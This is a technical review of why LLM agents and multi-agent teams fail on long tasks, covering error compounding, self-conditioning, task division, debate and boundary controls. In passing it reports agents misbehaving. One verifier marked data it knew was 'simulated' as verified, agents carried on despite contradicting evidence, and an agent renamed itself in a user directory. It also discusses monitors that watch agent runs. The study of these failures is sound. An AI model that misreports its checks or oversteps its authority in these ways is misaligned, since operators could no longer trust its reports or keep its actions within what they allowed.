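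Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in this range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time, without assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Both 99% figures in the table fall within the flat range, where either formula could be far off.

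The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those task times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

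A horizon measured on benchmark tasks may not transfer to ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. An agent with a 27-hour half-life should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks, models and standards of success differ. Still, a team that wants to know how long its agent can work dependably would have to test it on the team's own tasks.

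### Errors that make further errors likelier

The hazard models give the rate at which agents fail, but not the reason a step late in a run should be riskier than an early one. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task simple enough to rule out poor planning or missing knowledge as causes of failure. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

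Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B without step-by-step reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just one early mistake carried forward.

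Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than on the first turn, while the largest stayed almost perfect. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further in every model without step-by-step reasoning, including very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

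Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, and shorter windows helped more. This works for a running total because the last total is the only part of the history that matters. The refund agent could safely drop a finished request from its context, but it might also lose a manager's approval from twenty steps earlier.

Asking models to check their own work was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before adding each number, and to recalculate it from the start if necessary. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes when recalculating.

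The same Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use models that reason before acting, so the effect may be weaker in them than in the models that showed it most clearly. But resisting self-conditioning does not remove earlier errors. A reasoning model that adds the right number to a wrong total still has a wrong total.

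There is some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on a mistake. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Such behaviour can have other causes, and nobody altered the history of those runs to test whether the earlier mistakes caused it.

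### Why recovery matters as much as accuracy

In the *p*ⁿ model, these further errors would make no difference, since the first one has already ruined the run. They matter in practice because an agent can often still correct a mistake. A model with three states accounts for such corrections.

A run is sound while the agent's working information contains no significant error. It is contaminated when that information contains a significant error that has not yet done lasting harm, such as the wrong order in the refund agent's context. It has failed once the error has done lasting harm, for instance when the shop has paid out $85 that it cannot get back. At each step, a sound run becomes contaminated with probability *e*. A contaminated run returns to sound with probability *r*, fails with probability *f*, and otherwise stays contaminated.

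An error therefore ends in recovery with probability *r*/(*r* + *f*) and in failure with probability *f*/(*r* + *f*), if the run continues long enough. The rate of errors that eventually prove fatal is approximately

*e* × *f*/(*r* + *f*).

The next table applies the model to the 160-step queue, treated as a single chain, with *f* = 5%. A run succeeds if it is sound after the last step. The rates are invented for illustration.

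| Error rate *e* | Recovery rate *r* | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 45% |
| 0.2% | 0 | 73% |
| 1% | 20% | 71% |
| 1% | 45% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 84% |

The row with no recovery and a 1% error rate matches the *p*ⁿ model. If that agent has a 20% chance per step of repairing an error, its success rate rises from 20% to 71%, nearly as much as if its error rate fell to 0.2%. With that repair rate in place, halving the 1% error rate has the same effect as raising the chance of repair to 45%.

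The speed at which errors turn into lasting harm also matters. If the rate were 20% per step instead of 5%, the 71% would fall to 45%. The refund agent has little time to notice a wrong amount if it pays at once, and more if the shop holds payments until the end of the day. An independent check can stop errors before they enter the working state or raise *r* afterwards. But needless corrections add to *e*, as when an agent "repairs" a correct total.

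The three-state model also weakens Ord's 2025 inference that a constant hazard suggests agents recover poorly from mistakes. If *e*, *r* and *f* stay constant throughout a run, the success rate soon settles into exponential decay, however large *r* is. Recovery lengthens the half-life but doesn't change the general shape of the curve. Self-conditioning would change the shape, because *r* would fall as uncorrected errors built up.

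Evidence on how often agents recover is thin. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, information that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information. The sample excluded runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so it cannot be used to estimate *r*. It does show that the agents in these runs often had the time and information to recover.

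## Dividing a task among several agents

A fresh start lowered the error rate in Zhao's arithmetic chains, which is one reason to divide a long job among several agents, each with its own context. But every division adds a handoff, and the receiving agent has to work without any information the handoff leaves out. Whether dividing the job is worthwhile depends on the task and on how the agents share information.

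### Who sees what

Suppose the shop wants to know why refunds doubled last month. The explanation could be in the customers' messages, the order database or the suppliers' delivery records.

A single agent reads all three in turn and keeps its findings in one context, so it may notice that complaints about cracked kettles began the week a supplier changed its packaging. But its context also fills with material that turns out to be irrelevant.

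In a planner-executor design, one model call breaks the job into ordered steps, a separate agent carries out each step, and a final call turns the results into an answer. For example, one executor lists the products with the most refunds, and the next looks up their suppliers. The second executor sees its own instructions and the list, but not the customer messages used to make the list, so it cannot notice a pattern in the complaints.

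A central coordinator also assigns work, but the workers report back to it and it decides what to do next, usually over several rounds. Workers see only their own assignments and never contact each other. The coordinator can spot a conflict between two reports and send a worker back to check, as long as the reports include the relevant facts.

Independent workers run at the same time without communicating, and a final step combines their outputs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which this step joins the outputs without comparing them, so one worker's mistake goes straight into the answer.

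Peer agents work without a coordinator. Each produces an answer, then reads the others' answers and revises its own for a set number of rounds. Researchers call this debate when the agents criticise one another. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, which has a central coordinator but also lets workers send some messages to each other.

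### When a handoff pays for itself

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) works out when dividing a task should help. It models the task as a chain of *L* steps that must all succeed. A step that fails with probability *ε* has a loss of *g* = −ln(1 − *ε*), which is close to *ε* when *ε* is small. Losses add up over a run, and the chance of success is e^(−total loss). This is the *p*ⁿ model, except that *p* can change from step to step.

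A single agent starts with *c*₀ tokens of instructions and adds *k* tokens at each step, so its loss at step *t* is *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*). A fresh agent that starts from a note of *s* tokens has a loss of only *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*). Anchan and Sen call the difference the attention tax:

*a*ₜ = *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*) − *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*).

The handoff tax, *h*, is the extra loss caused by what the note leaves out. If a fresh agent takes over after every step, dividing the task gives a higher chance of success when

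*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1)*h*.

If errors don't become more frequent as the context grows, the left side is zero and a single agent is never worse. If the loss keeps rising without limit, dividing the task is better beyond a certain length. If the loss levels off, single-step agents eventually do better only if the attention tax ends up above *h*. Agents that take several steps each can still do better when it ends up below *h*, because each needs only one handoff and avoids the attention tax on all its steps.

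Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a handoff note takes 300. The loss rises in a straight line, *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*, and *h* is 0.02, equivalent to a 2% chance that a handoff spoils the run. For a straight line with slope *λ*, the condition becomes

*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5.

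A single agent therefore does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents does better on longer ones. A fresh agent loses 0.0305 per transaction, of which 0.02 comes from the handoff. The single agent's loss per transaction passes 0.0305 at the twelfth transaction, but the chain's total loss stays higher until the 22nd because its early handoffs were unnecessary.

Handing off after every transaction is also wasteful. On long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(*λk*)), or 4.5 here. By the same formulas, a single agent would almost never complete 100 transactions without an error, while a chain would succeed 5% of the time with one transaction per agent and 16% with five. The five-transaction chain would also overtake the single agent much sooner than the one-transaction chain would, at the eighth transaction.

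Handoffs limit how long a chain can be, however good the agents are. If *h* is 0.02, the 99 handoffs between 100 single-step agents are enough alone to reduce the success rate to 14%. A very long chain needs handoffs that lose almost nothing. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi run described under voting, for example, each step passes on the puzzle's complete state.

None of this strictly requires a second agent. A harness can clear the context and restart the same agent from a summary, with the same trade-off and the same handoff overhead.

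### A test on longer ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, such as a reversal of a deposit from up to twelve steps earlier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the note.

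The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions on each of another 100 ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Based on these measurements, the crossover is at 10 transactions. The table shows the share of ledgers with every scored step right. It leaves out percentage fees, which are wrong whenever the balance is already wrong.

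| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system was more accurate than the single agent at every ledger length, and all the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The single-agent predictions are a weak test because they used an error curve measured on the same runs, whereas the predictions for the divided system used none of its results. But every ledger was longer than the predicted crossover, which had an uncertainty range of 6 to 27 transactions, and the measured handoff tax was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The divided system still got only 11% of the longest ledgers right, so dividing the work did not make this model dependable.

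Dividing the task reduced input tokens from 2 million to 0.2 million per 100-transaction ledger, because a single agent rereads its growing context at every step.

An earlier pilot showed that the effect of a long context depends on what counts as an error. The same model solved arithmetic problems placed after irrelevant text, and its arithmetic was as good after 63,000 tokens as after none. However, it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses at the longest length and in none at the shortest. Nearly all of those responses still contained the right number. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the format instruction next to the question would fix much of this, which would be far simpler than adding agents.

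### The argument for one agent

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a general reason to prefer a single agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. By the data processing inequality, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context they came from, or *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* is mutual information. An agent with the full context could write the messages itself and then answer as their recipient would, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the recipient's.

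The argument assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly (an attention tax of zero, in Anchan and Sen's terms) and that the messages add no outside information. The inequality therefore describes what an ideal agent could do, and experiments are needed to measure how close real agents come.

Teams of agents usually use more computation than a single agent, which can make them look better than they are. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces while reasoning. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, while debate, the best of five team arrangements, reached 38.8%.

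With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and debate 42.0%. Two other arrangements in which every worker tackled the whole question also scored within a point of the single agent. The two in which a planner split the question still trailed it by about 3 and 4 points. The larger budget thus made up for the disadvantage of using extra workers, but not for that of dividing the question.

However, teams did better than the single agent with only 100 thinking tokens. No arrangement produced useful reasoning at that budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, debate was often the best arrangement. At 5,000 tokens it scored 47.0%, against 41.9% for the standard single agent. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%.

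Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context to test what happens when an agent cannot use it well. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still outperformed the planner with sequential executors, but at 70% it did clearly worse. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it. All the tasks were text questions without tools, so the results do not show what happens in long runs of actions.

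### Comparisons at equal budgets, and debate

A debate among five agents over three rounds makes about fifteen model calls, yet many studies compare such teams with a single model call. It is fairer to sample the single model several times and take the most common answer, or to give both sides the same budget. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies, with 516 team configurations, to find out how much the choice of baseline matters.

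Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than these stronger baselines. The gap was 5.1 points against repeated sampling and 1.2 points against baselines with matched resources. The teams' advantage disappeared in 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer and the study also reported repeated sampling.

The average describes these nine studies, not the whole field. Six of them were designed as sceptical audits, and the estimated range for a new study's result includes an advantage for teams. The nine include Tran and Kiela's results and some of Kim and colleagues', so the audit doesn't independently confirm either set of results.

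Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. The debate got 56.7% right using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right using about 14,000, though the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. When each agent received messages about a different question instead of its peers' answers, accuracy was still 55.0%, so the content of the debate contributed little. Debate also made wrong answers look more trustworthy, because all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers produced separately.

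A simple model shows how debate can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 20% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, wherever it starts. A group that starts at 50% improves, while one that starts at 70% falls to 65% after one round. The model assumes that these rates do not depend on how many peers are right, which is probably not quite true.

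Messages should be most useful when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw four shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The agents revealed all their private facts on only 6% of items. A stronger model might share more, but giving agents complementary information does not guarantee that they will combine it.

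### Work that divides well, and work that doesn't

Most of the evidence against teams of agents comes from short questions that don't strain a single agent's context. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram et al., 2026) also tests a task designed to strain that context, in which investors' transactions are embedded in long tables of prices. Each investor's transactions depend on one another, but different investors can be handled separately.

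Anchan and Sen describe a system that an expert designed around this structure. Each investor had one agent to extract the relevant data and another to calculate, and ordinary code controlled the order of work. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% with repeated sampling to 96.5% with this system, while the cost of the test rose only from $478 to $555. Frameworks that automatically design a team of agents gained at most 6.6 percentage points on the same task, at up to five times the cost.

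The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the number of agents, because the expert also supplied knowledge of the task and hard-coded the control flow. The size of the improvement also depended on the model. The open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 26.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o rose only from 22.1% to 22.6% because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors even on the smaller pieces of the task.

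Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison of arrangements. They ran 260 configurations, combining five arrangements with nine models from 2025 or earlier on six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total reasoning budget. The changes in the table are relative to a single agent's score.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Average success | Change, finance | Change, planning | Error amplification in traces |
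|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | – | – | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 11.4 | 37.0% | +57% | −70% | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 47.7% | +75% | −42% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% | +81% | −50% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | +73% | −39% | 5.1 |

In the finance tasks, separate workers could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time, and using a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the planning tasks, which required crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, using a coordinator lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three turns. The coordinator gave the recipe search and an inventory check to separate workers, although neither step needed its own worker, and the messages took up tokens that the agents could have used for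 reasoning.

Results on the other four benchmarks were smaller or mixed. Peers improved web research performance by 9%, while independent workers reduced it by 35%. Every team arrangement did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software. The average effect of using a team across all six benchmarks was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, which is plausible because a better agent leaves less to improve. However, this pattern was no longer significant at the 5% level in their statistical fit after they corrected for the number of terms tested. The threshold held in 94% of model and benchmark combinations on the two software and command-line benchmarks, but these used only 20 tasks each.

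### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues define two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent workers failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, so the 17.2 in the table does not mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.01 for teams with a central coordinator.

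Kim and colleagues estimate the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 by analysing the tokens in execution traces, and describe the measure as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. That description fits independent workers poorly, because they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in the paper's own error classification. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues attribute the high figure for independent workers to the lack of any step that could correct a mistake before it reached the output.

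The trace measure also did not significantly predict success in the paper's own fit once other features of the arrangements were included (*p* = 0.658). Only its interaction with the single agent's score was significant. Kim and colleagues used one value per arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the fit had just five values of the measure. The ordering is consistent with a coordinator catching some errors, but the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 does not estimate how many failures a coordinator prevents.

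### How finely to divide the work

Most comparisons change the prompts, tools and number of agents together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) varied the number of worker agents and kept nearly everything else fixed. The task was to decide the value-added tax (VAT) on sales between countries. It has five parts: classify the goods, find the jurisdiction, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the supplier or the customer must account for the tax.

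Ordinary code sent these parts to one, two, three or five workers, checked the format and consistency of their records, and retried a part if a check failed. Santos also tested a single agent without this control code. Each arrangement attempted 40 invented cases five times. The correct answers came from a program that applied the tax rules. The last column comes from a separate test with a deliberately false record.

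| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Accuracy with one false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no control code | 75.5% | 11,899 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 31.0% |

Two or three workers gave the best results, but the study was too small to establish this. Before seeing any results, Santos had set the criterion that two or three workers should clearly beat both one worker and five, and they did not clearly beat five. Santos also gave the single agent a longer prompt to bring its token use close to that of the two-worker system. With that prompt, the single agent scored 76.5%, and the remaining gap of 6.5 points between the two systems could have been chance. Santos estimates that a conclusive study would need about 90 cases.

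Dividing the work removed errors in choosing the jurisdiction, but dividing it further created more errors at the final decision. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong when choosing the jurisdiction, and with two workers, none did. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the final decision, where a worker had to reconcile records that others had written.

Santos then deliberately caused timeouts and a brief failure of the rate table. These faults made little difference in most arrangements because the control code retried the affected part. With one worker, a timeout raised accuracy to 88.0%. The restart led to about two extra attempts at the whole job, with checks on each, and nearly tripled token use.

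The false record did far more damage. Santos replaced one part's record with a wrong one that was correctly formatted and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with a single agent and by 46 to 48.5 points with multiple workers. The single agent's smaller loss is not strictly comparable, because Santos changed its record only after the agent had written the whole answer. The systems with control code later replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but the replacement could also be wrong, and by then other workers had often used the false record.

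## Keeping errors from passing between components

Unlike a timeout, a false record like the one in Santos's VAT experiment produces no error message and looks like any other record. Checks at the boundaries between components are meant to stop such errors, and which checks to use depends on where errors enter and how they spread.

### Tracing 95 failed runs

The most detailed evidence comes from 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts by two multi-agent systems to answer research questions. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of specialists for each question. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole trajectory and recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure, the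 path from that fault to the failure, and any information along the way that contradicted the error.

Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made despite adequate information, 26% with a fabrication, and 11% with a misread or dropped observation. Most of the rest began with handoffs, tools or defective instructions. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the manager garbled the question or replaced it with a different one when passing it to its group, so the specialists worked on the wrong task from the start.

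An error typically passed through five recorded hops between its origin and the failure. Most often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it.

Evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 68 runs, and in 60 of them (88%) no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

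Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but only four of these responses removed any of the false information. When agents replanned, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

Who&When allows a partial check on Claude's annotations, because people had already marked the decisive mistake in each run. The step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of that mark in 59% of the 88 runs. It was earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan already contained the assumption that the marked step acted on, and later in 11. This supports Claude's timing of the errors more than its classification of them, which Wang and colleagues call the hardest part of the protocol. The sample covers only about half of the available traces, and none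 of the runs changed an outside system, so it includes no errors such as a mistaken refund.

### Crashes scored as agent errors

While annotating the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator. The rejection ended the loop, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A text search of the whole collection, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), and 25 of those 26 ended with such an answer.

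Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web surfer. A team that trusted these labels might only rewrite the web surfer's instructions, although it also needs a harness that reports aborted runs as aborted. Researchers also use the collection to test methods for finding the responsible agent, and on these runs those methods are scored as correct when they name an agent that did not write the answer.

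### Early errors in coding agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in single agents. They studied 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models and three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and people reviewed every label and made the final decision.

In the 1,184 failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7. The median run was past recovery by about step 12, meaning that the annotators saw no successful correction after that point. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without any message. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder contained no project.

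Unverified assumptions of this kind caused 31% of the decisive errors, the largest share. Agents lacked the necessary knowledge in 24% and ignored or forgot a stated requirement in 15%.

The study also includes successful runs, which Wang and colleagues' sample lacks. In 71% of these successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs as in failed ones (74% and 72%). But agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. Harder tasks, where the signs are also harder to interpret, may explain some of this difference. Even so, both studies suggest that agents often fail despite already having useful evidence.

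### Why a symptom does not identify the missing control

Researchers usually analyse failed runs by labelling what went wrong. The best-known set of labels is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. The modes include repeating a step, withholding information and verifying incorrectly. Three annotators agreed closely when they labelled 15 traces (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model then labelled a set of 1,642 traces.

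Labels like these can show a developer where a system is weak. Cemri and colleagues changed the prompts and workflow of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and two versions of the changes raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. They also argue that standard message formats will not fix misalignment. In one of their traces, an agent failed to pass on what it knew about the username a login required. A message can leave out such a detail and still follow every formatting rule.

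But one label can cover different faults. Wang and colleagues applied MAST to their own runs and found incorrect verification in 44 of them. The underlying error was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective brief in 2.

The label "incorrect verification" doesn't identify which control to add, because it covers errors with different causes. Suppose a checking agent in the shop approves an $85 refund that should have been $60. If the first agent invented the amount, the shop needs a rule that every amount must have a source. If the look-up tool returned the wrong order, someone has to compare the order with the customer's message. If the manager passed on another customer's request, the checker needs to see the original request.

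The labels also depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, occur only when agents share one process, not when each agent keeps a private context. Teams with private contexts have other problems that MAST does not include, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability.

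### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also listed the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it, and chose the most direct one. It could list several controls per run, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Control | What it inspects | Could have reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Evidence the working agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
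| Task contract | The work, against goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-reading the environment | A belief, against the current files, pages or records | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stall rule | Repetition, lack of progress, spent budget | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded sources | Where a stored fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Proposed actions and the evidence for them | 33% | 0 runs |
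| Runtime policy | Each tool call and its arguments | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | The result, against an executable criterion | 21% | 8 runs |
| Coordination protocol | Messages and changes of state between agents | 19% | 4 runs |
| Separation of data from commands | Where data and instructions came from | 4% | 1 run |
| Checkpoint | A saved copy of the agent's state | 1% | 0 runs |

These are judgements about written records. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control added, so the table is better for choosing what to test than for predicting how many failures a control would prevent. Some figures also follow from how the controls are defined. A judge gets credit for reading evidence the agent did not use, so its 74% is bound to be close to the 72% of runs that contained contradicting evidence. A checkpoint scores low because saving a copy of the agent's state does not detect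 errors, although restoring that state would have been enough in 35 runs if something else had detected the error.

### Typed messages

Schemas, which the table omits, are the easiest boundary check for developers to add. A schema lists the fields a message must contain, with the type and permitted range of each. The harness rejects any message that does not fit and can ask the model to rewrite it. This reliably catches a missing amount or a word where a number belongs. Similarly, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes a formal system whose rules make mismatched connections between agents impossible, but notes that the behavior of connected agents still has to be tested.

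In the refund agent, one component might decide whether a customer qualifies and send the payment component an order number, an amount and a reason. If the faulty look-up returns the toaster instead of the cracked kettle, the message contains the toaster's order number, $85 and "damaged on arrival". It passes every check because the order exists, the amount is below $200 and no more than the customer paid for that order, and the reason is on the permitted list. The shop then refunds the toaster instead of the kettle.

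One remedy is to have the harness attach the customer's original message so the payment component can compare the product in the complaint with the product on the order. If the model filled in the product name itself, it might write "toaster" in both places.

A faulty message seems to do much less harm when the recipient has a second route to the original information. Wang and colleagues cite *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which injected faults into messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure kept a 53% success rate because another path preserved the evidence, while teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy kept about 3%.

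An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly makes a more optimistic case for validating every handoff. If an agent is right with probability *p* and validation catches a share *v* of its errors, each handoff succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

If each agent succeeds 98% of the time (*p*) and validation catches 90% of errors (*v*), a chain of ten agents succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 82% without validation. But the 90% is an assumption, and the formula treats every caught error as corrected. If a schema caught only 10% of errors because the rest were well-formed, the chain would succeed only 83% of the time.

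Agents don't reliably catch errors that a schema misses. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence.

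### A task contract fixed at the start

A task contract records the required outcome, what is out of scope, the limits on the agent's authority, and the evidence needed to show that the task is complete. The contract stays fixed during the run, even if the plan changes. If every component receives the original contract instead of another component's paraphrase, it can detect the kind of substitution that ruined the ten CaptainAgent runs. If a contract had excluded changes to the user directory, the harness could have blocked the agent from renaming itself "Alex Turner".

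A contract could also catch the toaster refund if it required the refunded product to match the one in the complaint and some component checked this. But a contract cannot supply a missing rule, such as the one the shop needed for gift-voucher orders.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much stated requirements help a monitor spot a failing run. The monitor, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), read the opening part of a run and judged whether it was already past recovery. It identified 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. The gain was largest, from 3% to 22%, where the agent had ignored a requirement. However, the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the run was past recovery, so it mostly detected failures that had already happened.

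Checking an agent's work against the project before it writes any code should catch errors earlier. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested this with an agent that writes a specification, a plan and a task list before it starts coding. Before each stage, a read-only search collected relevant files and conventions. After each stage, a validator checked, for example, that the files named in the plan existed and that the required libraries were present.

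These additions raised the average quality score, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6, from 3.51 to 3.66 out of 5 across 32 features in five open-source projects. The validator alone raised it to 3.57 and the searches alone to 3.53. A typical run took 37 minutes instead of 24. In blind comparisons of the results of six tasks, however, people cast 19 votes for the version without the additions, 8 for the version with them and 33 for a tie.

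Taghavi and Bhavani also added the searches and checks to a simpler agent that goes straight to coding. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, its success rate rose from 56.5% to 58.2%. The gain is about five issues, which could be chance. These results show at most a small benefit from early checks, though the idea is sensible.

### A recorded source for every stored fact

Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from. If the harness stores only facts that have a source, the refund agent cannot record "return received" for a parcel it never looked up. Provenance was the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, and most of those 20 runs began with a fabrication.

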